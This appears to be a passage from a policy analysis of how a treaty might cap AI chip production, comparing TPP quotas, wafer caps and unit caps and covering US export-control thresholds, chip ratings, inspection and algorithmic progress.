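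The replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, the kind that scientific simulations needed. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all others. The weights differ because vector machines came closer to their peak speed in practice. The bureau had considered formulas that included memory or the links between processors, but found them hard to define or too dependent on manufacturers' confidential data.

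APP would be a very poor measure of today's AI chips. Lockwood's technical notes list the B300's 64-bit speed as 1.2 trillion operations per second, compared with 37 trillion for the B200, so APP would rate the newer chip at about a thirtieth of the older one. Short operations inflated the earlier measure, but AI chips now use them for most of their useful work.

A treaty that lasts for decades will probably have to change its measure too, and the conversion can make the limit stricter or looser. In 2006, the bureau converted some thresholds by finding a processor at the old threshold, calculating its APP and rounding up. For one threshold, that processor was Intel's 386, from the 1980s. Suppose the parties to a chip treaty converted a quota of 15.8 billion TPP into 16-bit speed. If they used the H100 as the reference, the new quota would equal the 16-bit speed of a million H100s, but if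 they used the B300, it would be 36% lower. The treaty should name the reference chip, or the method for choosing it, before anyone knows which parties the choice would favour.

### Why the 2022 chip test failed

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, applied only to chips that met both of two thresholds, as Nvidia's A100 did. According to eeNews Europe, the thresholds were 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth (the speed of a chip's links to other chips) and 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second.

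Nvidia responded with the A800. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* reports that the chip's interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, while other key specifications stayed virtually the same. Nvidia then made the H800, a version of the H100 with about half the interconnect speed, according to Data Center Dynamics.

The Bureau of Industry and Security learned that chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled ones. Its October 2023 rule therefore based the control on arithmetic performance alone. In reply to one comment, the bureau wrote that it was keeping the interconnect criterion, but the new thresholds don't include one. The rule also replaced the 2022 measure, which relied on an undefined "operation", with total processing performance (TPP).

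The bureau added a second measure, performance density, in TPP per square millimetre of die, so that buyers could not replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones. The H100, with a TPP of 15,800 and a die of 814 square millimetres, has a density of about 19.4. The rule controls data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower tier, with lighter requirements, starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

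Within weeks, Nvidia had designed the H20 to fit the rules. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. It uses the H100's die, so its performance density is 2.9, and it narrowly misses both sets of criteria for the lower tier. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

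A quota on total TPP doesn't need a density rule, because two small chips use as much of the quota as one chip that is twice as fast. But if the quota exempts small chips, manufacturers could avoid it by splitting performance across several of them. The 2023 rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that manufacturers don't design or market for data centres. Under a quota with the same exemption, four such chips could together outperform an H100 without using any of the quota.

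### What the same total can buy

The table shows what 15.8 billion TPP provides if manufacturers use all of it on one chip model. The last two columns compare the result with a million H100s.

| Chip | Chips allowed | Total 16-bit speed | Total memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 6,670,000 | 1.00 | 8.0 |
| B200 | 395,000 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
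| B300 | 282,000 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Rubin | 113,000 | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Rubin's 16-bit speed is the least certain entry because it relies on Chu and colleagues' estimate that the chip is about 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell in that format.

### Counting short operations

TPP counts a 4-bit operation as half an 8-bit one, regardless of how useful it is to developers. DataCrunch, a cloud provider, lists the B200 that Nvidia sells outside its large racks at 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000. The B300 has a TPP of 56,000 but performs the same number of 8-bit operations per second as the B200, 4,500 trillion.

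A developer who trains in 8-bit arithmetic gains nothing from the B300's extra speed, but each chip uses 56% more quota. The 282,000 B300s in the table would give that developer only 0.64 million H100-equivalents, so the quota would be 36% tighter than intended. If 4-bit operations could do everything 8-bit operations do, the same chips would be worth 2.0 million H100-equivalents, and the quota would be twice as loose as intended. Better training methods could therefore triple the useful output of B300s already installed.

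The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) found no evidence that leading companies were using Blackwell's 4-bit speed to train large models in late 2025, though it expected some to try in 2026. Companies were further along in using 4-bit numbers for inference (running a trained model), where NVIDIA claims that its own 4-bit format often comes within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy. Older chips also get part of the benefit, because they can store a model in 4-bit numbers and calculate in 8-bit.

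IFP handles the uncertainty by calculating everything twice, once using 8-bit speed and once counting each 4-bit operation as a full 8-bit one, which triples the rating of a B300 in a rack. The choice changes its estimate of the American advantage over China in computing power produced in 2026, assuming no exports or smuggling, from 21-fold to 49-fold. A cautious treaty could adopt the second method. At 14,000 trillion operations per second, the B300 would then count as 112,000 TPP, and the quota would allow only 141,000 of them.

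Another correction is to measure one fixed format, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does with 16-bit floating-point numbers. But manufacturers can drop whichever format the treaty measures. The B300 performs only 150 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second, down from the B200's 4,500 trillion. A quota based on that format would rate the B300 at 1,200 TPP, a thirtieth of the B200's rating, although the two chips are equally fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

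Nvidia cut back the B300's circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, so a TPP quota filled with B300s would give scientists who need that format about 98% less computing than one filled with B200s. Because TPP counts only a chip's highest-scoring format, a quota also rewards speeding up the other formats. Nvidia could raise the B300's 8-bit speed by 56%, until its 8-bit and 4-bit scores were equal, without using any more quota. The same TPP total would then allow 56% more computing for 8-bit training. The parties could prevent this by keeping separate totals for 8-bit and 4-bit speed, though that would require a second account.

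### Memory and interconnect

A language model writes an answer one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read much of the model from memory, so memory bandwidth often limits speed more than arithmetic does. Arithmetic matters more for training and for reading a long prompt.

The H100 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at 8-bit arithmetic, but Tom's Hardware lists the H20's memory bandwidth at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reports that the H20 generates up to 20% more tokens per second than the H100, which roughly matches its advantage in bandwidth. A quota of 15.8 billion TPP would allow 6.7 times as many H20s as H100s, and together they could generate up to eight times as many tokens per second. Making that many H20s would take about 190,000 wafers, half of what the four largest designers used in 2025,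 so a wafer cap would stop manufacturers long before they used up the quota.

A smaller gap exists even between chips that have not been weakened. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100. *Memory-Bound Inference*, a set of personal technical notes by calwoo, lists the H200's memory as 141 gigabytes and its bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes per second. Replacing H100s with H200s loosens the quota by 43% for work limited by memory bandwidth and hardly at all for training.

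Without a quota, memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that bandwidth doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or grew by a factor of about 1.23 a year. If TPP per chip grows by a factor of 1.6 a year, the number of chips allowed under a constant quota falls faster than each chip's bandwidth rises, and total bandwidth shrinks by 23% a year. If these trends continued, the quota would gradually tighten for inference. But a binding quota gives manufacturers a reason to add memory bandwidth, which doesn't raise TPP, so drafters shouldn't rely on that tightening.

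Interconnect can matter even more for particular tasks. Nvidia advertises that its GB200, the rack version of the B200, runs models 30 times as fast as the H200. A GB200 uses only 2.5 times as much quota, so if that claim held generally, switching to it would loosen the quota twelvefold. IFP argues that Nvidia compared the best case for the newer chip with the worst case for the older one. The comparison uses 4-bit arithmetic only for the GB200 and relies on a larger, faster network that most tasks don't need. After correcting for this, IFP estimates Blackwell's advantage per dollar at anywhere from none to fivefold for inference and about 1.5-fold for training.

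One possible correction is a separate limit on memory bandwidth, which the January 2026 rule on sales to China already sets for each chip. The rule also largely solves the definition problem that troubled officials in 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires that a chip's bandwidth to any external memory count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so a designer can't keep a connection out of both categories by relabelling it.

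A production quota could use the same definitions to limit total memory bandwidth as well. If the example also capped bandwidth at that of a million H100s, 3.35 million terabytes per second, it would allow at most 838,000 H20s or 698,000 H200s. For Rubin, the TPP limit would still be the tighter one, at 113,000 chips. But the bureau's definition covers only separate memory chips, so a processor that kept an entire model in memory on its own die would add nothing to the bandwidth total.

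### Peak speed and actual speed

TPP is a theoretical maximum. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it assumes good cooling, data already next to the arithmetic circuits, no delays from memory and no operation waiting for another's result. Real workloads rarely meet all of these conditions. Meta, for example, reported using 38% to 43% of peak speed when it trained Llama 3.1.

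Software engineers can raise the share of a chip's peak speed that is used in practice without changing the hardware. If the typical share rises from 40% to 50%, each chip does 25% more work and the quota loosens by the same amount. This applies to old chips as well as new ones, but the gain is limited, since a chip running at 100% of its peak speed would do only 2.5 times as much work as one running at 40%.

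Specialised hardware can also reduce waste. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) explains that a chip reading prompts leaves most of its memory bandwidth idle, while one generating tokens leaves much of its arithmetic idle. Operators can get more work from the same TPP by giving the two jobs to different chips. TPP can also overstate a chip's useful performance. According to the same article, the Rubin CPX, a chip for reading prompts, probably can't sustain anything close to its peak on about 800 watts. If so, its owner would use up quota for speed that the chip couldn't deliver.

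Weak software also makes the quota tighter for some countries than for others. IFP considers the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips wider in practice than in their specifications, because Huawei's software is less reliable. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a Chinese company using Huawei chips would therefore get less work from each unit of TPP than an American company using Nvidia's.

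The 0.9 and 0.3 weights in APP were meant to correct for this kind of difference. A treaty could set similar weights for classes of AI chips, based on agreed benchmark tests. But every party would want low weights for its own chips, and a company could delay improving its software until after the test. Peak speed is a poor guide to useful work, but it is harder to manipulate, so it is probably the better choice for a limit meant to last.

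### Checking declared performance

Even peak figures vary between published specifications. For a system of eight B300s, NVIDIA lists both 144,000 and 108,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The lower figure is the dense speed and gives a TPP of 54,000 per chip. Other dense figures give 56,000, or 60,000 for the version in large racks. The example quota would allow about 29,000 more chips at a TPP of 54,000 than at 60,000.

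CSET notes that makers of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary computers, rarely publish the operations per second needed to calculate TPP. CSET instead works out this figure from the number of cores, the operations per core in each clock cycle and the clock speed. CPUs can temporarily run above their base clock speed, and CSET found no official guidance on which speed to use. If a CPU could run at 2 or 3 gigahertz, using the higher speed would raise its TPP by 50%. CSET found a few CPUs above the export thresholds, so a quota would need a rule for CPUs.

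Manufacturers usually advertise high ratings, but they would want low ones under a quota, so independent tests would matter more than they do now. The January 2026 rule requires a laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity are no higher than declared. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. The bureau can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time.

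The laboratory can test a representative sample from each batch instead of every chip, but the rule sets no sample size. If 1% of the chips in a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A treaty could adopt most of this procedure, though China would be very unlikely to accept tests that only American laboratories could perform. The parties could use joint laboratories or let each side test a sample of the other's chips.

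Tests are much worse at detecting hidden capacity. A laboratory can measure how fast a chip runs with the software supplied, but it can't prove that different software wouldn't make the chip faster. When Nvidia introduced the A800, a spokesperson said that it "cannot be programmed to exceed" the US limit. TechYes (2022) points out that Nvidia had made a similar promise about limiters meant to make its graphics cards less attractive for mining cryptocurrency, and users soon got around them.

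How the manufacturer disables a function therefore matters, because a change in software might be reversible, while a broken connection on the die is very hard to repair. CSET describes how Intel first disabled a set of instructions in its 2021 Alder Lake processors through microcode, the low-level software inside the chip, and later disabled them physically. Nvidia made the H20 by disabling parts of an existing design. If owners could somehow restore 6.67 million H20s to the H100's full speed, the chips' total performance would rise from the 15.8 billion TPP counted against the limit to 105 billion.

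The registry could guard against this by rating each chip at the full speed of its die unless the manufacturer proved that it had physically disabled the unused part. Performance density would help inspectors decide where to look. If a chip has a density of 2.9 and its die otherwise reaches 19.4, much of the silicon is probably switched off.

### Algorithms that need less computation

No hardware measure captures improvements in algorithms. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold reduction per year (interval 1.8 to 5.3), close to the threefold reduction that Scher and colleagues cite. Epoch's estimate is based on how well models predict text, so it leaves out most gains from later stages of training.

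If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year and the quota stays at Q, the yearly additions are worth:

effective additions in year t = Q × a^(t − 1)

The table shows these additions in year 5, in millions of H100-equivalents at the efficiency of year 1. All paths start at one million. The unit cap path uses the high case, in which chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year. Uncapped computing power grows by a factor of 2.5 a year.

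| | Algorithms improve 1.8-fold a year | 2.8-fold | 5.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant TPP quota | 11 | 64 | 780 |
| Unit cap | 71 | 420 | 5,100 |
| No cap | 420 | 2,500 | 30,000 |

Even in the slowest case, better algorithms loosen a constant TPP quota more than better chips loosen a unit cap, which reaches 6.6 million by year 5 if algorithms don't improve. A model trained with 64 times the effective computation isn't 64 times as capable, but the figures show how quickly the computation needed for a given capability falls. Sixteen H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After four years of algorithmic progress at the central rate, they could get the same result in about 11 days.

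Cutting the quota can't fully offset better algorithms, because they also run on chips that companies already own. If the parties banned all new chips, the effective computing power of the existing stock would still grow until enough of those chips had worn out. Just to keep the effective computing power added each year constant, the parties would have to cut the TPP quota by 65% a year at the central rate, or by 45% to 81% across Epoch's range.

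The usual reply is that if computing power stops growing, capability still grows more slowly, whatever happens to algorithms, because the effects of hardware and algorithms multiply. At the central rate, effective additions take four years to grow 64-fold under a constant TPP quota, compared with just over two years without a cap. The quota might also slow algorithms, because researchers need computing power to test new ideas. IFP, for example, expects a larger supply of chips in the United States to support more experiments with new designs and training methods.

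A shortage of chips could also speed up algorithmic progress, because each saving in computation would be worth more and companies may put more effort into efficiency. If the shortage slowed algorithmic progress to a factor of 2 a year, the constant quota would provide 16 million effective H100-equivalents in year 5 instead of 64 million. If it raised the factor to 4, the quota would provide 256 million. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, and a chip quota can't control either of them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also prohibits some AI research. That addresses the problem more directly, but a research ban is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

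## Choosing between a schedule, an index and a combination

Only a TPP quota allows the same computing performance however fast chips improve. A unit cap with scheduled cuts misses its target by up to about half over six years. A wafer cap that the parties reset every two years misses by more, but its error doesn't keep growing. The designs also differ in how well inspectors can enforce them and in which companies and countries lose from them.

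### Four designs, three futures

All four designs start from the example of one million H100s and aim to keep additions at one million H100-equivalents a year. The first is a fixed cap of one million chips. The second cuts that number by 32% a year, which offsets a growth factor of 1.47, midway between the low and high cases. The third is a quota of 15.8 billion TPP a year. The fourth starts at 28,600 wafers. At the end of years 2 and 4, the parties measure that year's average performance per wafer and set the number of wafers for the next two years based on that figure.

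Performance per chip grows by a factor of 1.35 a year in the first future and 1.6 in the second, while performance per wafer grows by 1.3 and 1.5. In the third future, both grow by only 10% a year except in year 4, when every manufacturer switches to chips 3.5 times as fast. That jump is as large as the one from Nvidia's B200 to Rubin. By year 6, chips improve 5.1-fold in the third future, compared with 4.5-fold in the first and 10.5-fold in the second.

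The first table shows admitted performance in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Growth of 1.35** | | | | | | | |
| Fixed unit cap | 1.00 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 2.46 | 3.32 | 4.48 | 14.4 |
| Scheduled cuts | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| TPP quota | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
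| Wafer cap with resets | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 1.30 | 1.69 | 8.3 |
| **Growth of 1.6** | | | | | | | |
| Fixed unit cap | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.56 | 4.10 | 6.55 | 10.5 | 26.3 |
| Scheduled cuts | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.40 | 1.53 | 7.5 |
| TPP quota | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Wafer cap with resets | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 10.0 |
| **Slow start, then a jump** | | | | | | | |
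| Fixed unit cap | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 4.24 | 4.66 | 5.12 | 17.3 |
| Scheduled cuts | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 5.4 |
| TPP quota | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 6.0 |
| Wafer cap with resets | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 3.85 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 9.4 |

The second table shows how many thousands of chips each design allows.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
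|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed unit cap, all futures | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Scheduled cuts, all futures | 1,000 | 680 | 463 | 315 | 214 | 146 |
| TPP quota, growth of 1.35 | 1,000 | 741 | 549 | 406 | 301 | 223 |
| TPP quota, growth of 1.6 | 1,000 | 625 | 391 | 244 | 153 | 95 |
| TPP quota, slow start | 1,000 | 909 | 826 | 236 | 215 | 195 |
| Wafer cap, growth of 1.35 | 1,000 | 963 | 713 | 687 | 391 | 377 |
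| Wafer cap, growth of 1.6 | 1,000 | 938 | 586 | 549 | 229 | 215 |
| Wafer cap, slow start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 909 | 909 | 236 | 236 |

The fixed unit cap allows more than its target from year 2 in every future, and by year 6 it allows 4.5 to 10.5 times the intended amount. With scheduled cuts, the amount allowed in year 6 is 35% below target in the slower steady future and 53% above it in the faster one. In the third future, the schedule is tightest in year 3, when it allows 44% less than the target, and the jump then raises the amount to 33% above target.

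The wafer cap overshoots because each reset is based on past chip performance. Chips are a year better than the ones the parties measured by year 3, and two years better by year 4. In the faster steady future, the cap therefore admits between 1.5 and 2.25 times its target in every year after the first. The schedule does better over six years, but its error compounds, and it would pass 2.25 times the target in year 11. The wafer cap handles the jump worst. The jump comes just after the parties have reset the number, so the cap admits 2.85 million H100-equivalents too many in year 4, and those chips are still in service after the next reset.

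Combining resets with scheduled cuts works much better than either alone. Suppose the parties also cut the number of wafers by 29% a year, to offset the central growth factor of 1.4, and allow for a year of such growth at each reset. In both steady futures, the cap stays within 15% of its target as long as the parties keep resetting it. The jump still raises the year 4 figure to 1.96 million, but the six-year total is 5.9 million, almost exactly as planned. For a unit cap, yearly cuts of 32% plus the same resets keep the error below 19% in the steady futures.

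These results don't account for manufacturers responding with larger packages, which would loosen both unit caps but hardly affect the wafer cap or the TPP quota. The TPP quota meets its target exactly only when computing power is measured in TPP, which can diverge from useful computing power over time.

### When an index beats a fixed number

Environmental economists have studied a similar choice for pollution limits. A government can fix the permitted quantity of emissions in advance or tie it to an index such as economic output, so that the limit rises in a boom and falls in a recession. *Indexed regulation* (Newell and Pizer, 2008) finds that an index works better than a fixed limit if it usually moves in the same direction as the quantity the government would have chosen with hindsight, and doesn't swing much more widely than that quantity. Otherwise, indexing adds more error than it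 removes.

In symbols, let q be the quantity that turns out to be best and x the index. The coefficient of variation, CV, is a variable's standard deviation divided by its mean, and ρ is the correlation between q and x. Provided that ρ is positive, the index is better when:

(CV of x ÷ CV of q) ÷ ρ < 2, approximately

Suppose the best emissions level varies by 5% around its mean and output by 4%. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the left side is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, so the index is better. If the correlation is 0.3, the left side is 0.8 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.7, so a fixed quantity is better.

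The 2 comes from comparing average squared errors. A fixed limit set at the mean of q has an average squared error of σq², where σq is the standard deviation of q. An indexed limit of r × x, with r chosen so that the limit is right on average, has an error of:

σq² − 2rρσqσx + r²σx²

This is smaller than σq² when rσx < 2ρσq. Dividing both sides by the mean of q gives the condition above.

For chips, the fixed quantity in this theory corresponds to a schedule of cuts, because the drafter has already built the expected growth into the schedule. The index is the inverse of performance per chip, which is how a TPP quota adjusts the number of chips. For small forecast errors, the condition depends on how much more total performance the parties would want to allow if chips turned out faster than forecast. If chips are 10% faster than forecast, a schedule allows 10% more total performance, while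 a TPP quota allows no increase. The TPP quota is therefore closer to the ideal if the parties would want an increase of less than 5%.

When chips improve faster than expected, the best quota for a safety limit should probably stay the same or fall, since faster chips don't make a given amount of computing power any safer. But if an export rule aims to keep other countries a fixed distance behind the leaders, their best quota could rise by nearly the full 10%, because the leaders' clusters probably grow faster too. A schedule written in chips would then suit the rule better than a constant TPP quota.

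The theory applies to a safety limit, with some reservations. One is that it treats an overshoot and a shortfall of the same size as equally harmful, whereas for a safety limit an overshoot is worse. This difference strengthens the case for an index, because a schedule needs a large safety margin.

The other two reservations weaken the case for an index. First, a chip designer can change a chip's TPP rating, whereas a polluter can do little to change national output. Second, an index helps only if the parties know its value in time. A registry has a chip's rating before the chip ships, but the wafer cap in the example relies on figures that are one or two years old.

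Economists in the same literature also compare limiting a quantity with charging a price for it. Newell and Pizer build on the economist Martin Weitzman's 1974 result that a price works better when the benefit of each further reduction changes little compared with its cost. If danger rises steeply beyond some amount of computing power, a fee on each unit of TPP is risky, because nobody knows in advance how much companies would still buy.

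Auctioned permits fix the total and let the price vary. In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, governments delay superintelligence to 2040. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes how the state in that scenario auctions tradable permits to build computing hardware and robots. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong commentary, the scenario lets production grow fourfold a year. At that rate, a quota of one million H100-equivalents in year 1 would pass one billion in year 6, so counting in H100-equivalents and auctioning the permits don't by themselves make a limit strict.

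### What each design asks of inspectors

| Design | Inspectors count | They also need | Main way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit cap, fixed or scheduled | Packages at packaging plants | A definition of one package | Larger packages |
| Wafer cap with resets | Wafer starts at fabs | A list of AI chip designs, and average performance every two years | Mislabelled wafers, or poor figures in the year of measurement |
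| TPP quota | Packages of each model | A certified rating for every version | Hidden capacity, or chips recorded as a slower model |

A wafer cap needs inspectors in the fewest places. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that most AI chips came from a family of TSMC processes that probably only two or three fabs could run, although the main designers have since moved to a newer family. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that chipmakers log each batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which regulators would compare with fab output and shipping records. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also lists inspections to check that a fab makes only authorised designs, which would help inspectors decide which wafers count towards the cap.

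Resetting the cap is harder than counting wafers. The parties could calculate TPP per wafer without asking manufacturers for their secret yields. They would divide the total TPP of the chips shipped in a year by the number of wafers started, adjusting for the months between starting a wafer and shipping its chips. But they would then need chips' TPP ratings, as they would under a TPP quota, though less often. Manufacturers would also have a reason to hold back finished dies in a measurement year, because a result 10% too low would give them 11% more wafers for the next two years.

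The extra work of certifying every chip model depends on what else the agreement requires. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication to installation. Governments would also keep a register of all clusters above the 16-chip threshold, listing the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, and update it at least every 90 days. With those records, a TPP quota would need little more than an agreed table of ratings. If an agreement only let inspectors check what left a few fabs, a wafer count might be all they could get. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors had this kind of access to a Soviet missile plant and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles as they left. Similar checks on a truck full of chips would reveal little about the chips' speed.

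All the designs that tighten over time need increasingly accurate inspections. In year 1, 10,000 undeclared H100s would add 1% to the example's quota. By year 6 of the faster steady future, the TPP quota covers only 95,000 chips, so 10,000 undeclared ones would add more than 10%. That year's wafer cap is only 8,500, about 700 a month, and a small hidden production line could match it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider covert fabs for frontier chips infeasible today but expect them to become feasible as the computing power needed for a violation falls. They expect hidden data centres to become impossible to find before then.

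### Who gains and who loses

Nvidia and Huawei would want production limits set in different units. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, which gives Huawei 20% of their combined output. In H100-equivalents, the estimates are 0.88 million for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, and Huawei's share is less than 4%.

If the parties divided the example's quota in proportion to the number of chips in each company's 2026 output, Huawei would get about 203,000 chips, worth 119,000 H100-equivalents at its current average performance. If they divided it by the total performance of that output, Huawei would get only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 63,000 chips. China would therefore prefer to divide a quota by chip numbers, and the United States by performance. Splitting a TPP quota equally would instead favor China, because each company would get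 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 850,000 of Huawei's chips or 128,000 of Nvidia's.

Counting wafers would put Huawei in between. Its Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about a seventh as many as Nvidia's B300, but its two dies are only half the size of the B300's. Before losses to defects, a wafer of B300s therefore has about three times the TPP of a wafer of Ascend 950s. Huawei's real disadvantage is probably larger, because its Chinese fabs use a less mature process.

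Resets could hurt Huawei badly even if its share was fair at the start. The company plans to double performance per chip in each of its next two generations. Epoch AI expects most of that to come from larger dies or more dies per package, since the fab's next process increases transistor density by only about 20%. This approach would give Huawei more computing power under a unit cap but hardly any more under a wafer cap. In the future with a jump, the year-5 reset cuts the number of wafers by 74%. Companies whose chips had made the jump would keep their computing power, while a company whose performance per wafer hadn't changed would lose 74% of it. Under a TPP quota, a company's chip numbers fall only when its own chips improve.

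Smaller manufacturers would also do better under a TPP quota than under a limit on the number of chips, where makers of more powerful chips could outbid them for slots. The parties could reserve part of the quota for new companies.

Fabs lose business under every design that tightens the cap. In the faster steady future, the wafer cap falls by 70% by year 5, even though designers sell more total performance than in year 1. Much of that loss would fall on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no seat on the draft treaty's council. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Taiwan would have more reason to cooperate if the parties used some of the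 revenue from permit auctions to compensate fabs.

If a reset requires a vote, one party that would lose from it can block it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let governments adjust quotas in response to risk, demand and geopolitics. They cite the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets yearly production quotas for controlled drugs according to expected legitimate use. That agency can decide alone, but the draft treaty's council needs consensus. A formula in the treaty could make resets automatic. If a party disputed the data, the ordinary yearly cut would apply until the dispute was settled.

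### The order of decisions

A drafter can take the decisions in this order, because each one narrows the next.

1. **The purpose.** The limit can hold yearly additions, the installed stock or one party's position relative to another. A limit on additions needs a constant total. A limit on the stock also needs reliable records of retired chips, and Scher and colleagues' draft treats broken chips as working until the technical body certifies that they have been destroyed. A limit on relative position has to grow with the computing power of the reference country.

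2. **The unit counted.** TPP is the best choice for additions or stock if inspectors can identify every chip model. If they have access only to fabs, wafers are the next best. Counting packages is the weakest option, so a cap on packages should come with a ceiling on performance per chip.

3. **The correction.** A TPP quota needs no correction for faster chips, though the parties may want to cut it to offset better algorithms. A wafer cap needs both yearly cuts of about 29% and regular resets. A unit cap needs resets and yearly cuts of 32%, or 37.5% if the parties would rather err on the strict side.

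4. **The review trigger.** Reviews every two years suit the wafer and unit caps, with an extra cut whenever admitted performance runs more than 25% above target. A shortfall should wait for the regular review. In the future with a jump, the scheduled unit cap is 44% below target in year 3. If the parties had raised it to 826,000 chips that year to make up the difference, and then resumed the yearly cuts, the jump would have admitted 2.4 million H100-equivalents in year 4 instead of 1.3 million.

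5. **The body that sets chip ratings.** It should be separate from the council that sets the quota, and no country should be able to veto the rating of its own chips. Until the body has certified a new model, the registry should count it at the full speed of its die, so that delay doesn't benefit the manufacturer. The body should also record each chip's memory, which the draft treaty already uses alongside performance to decide which clusters to monitor.
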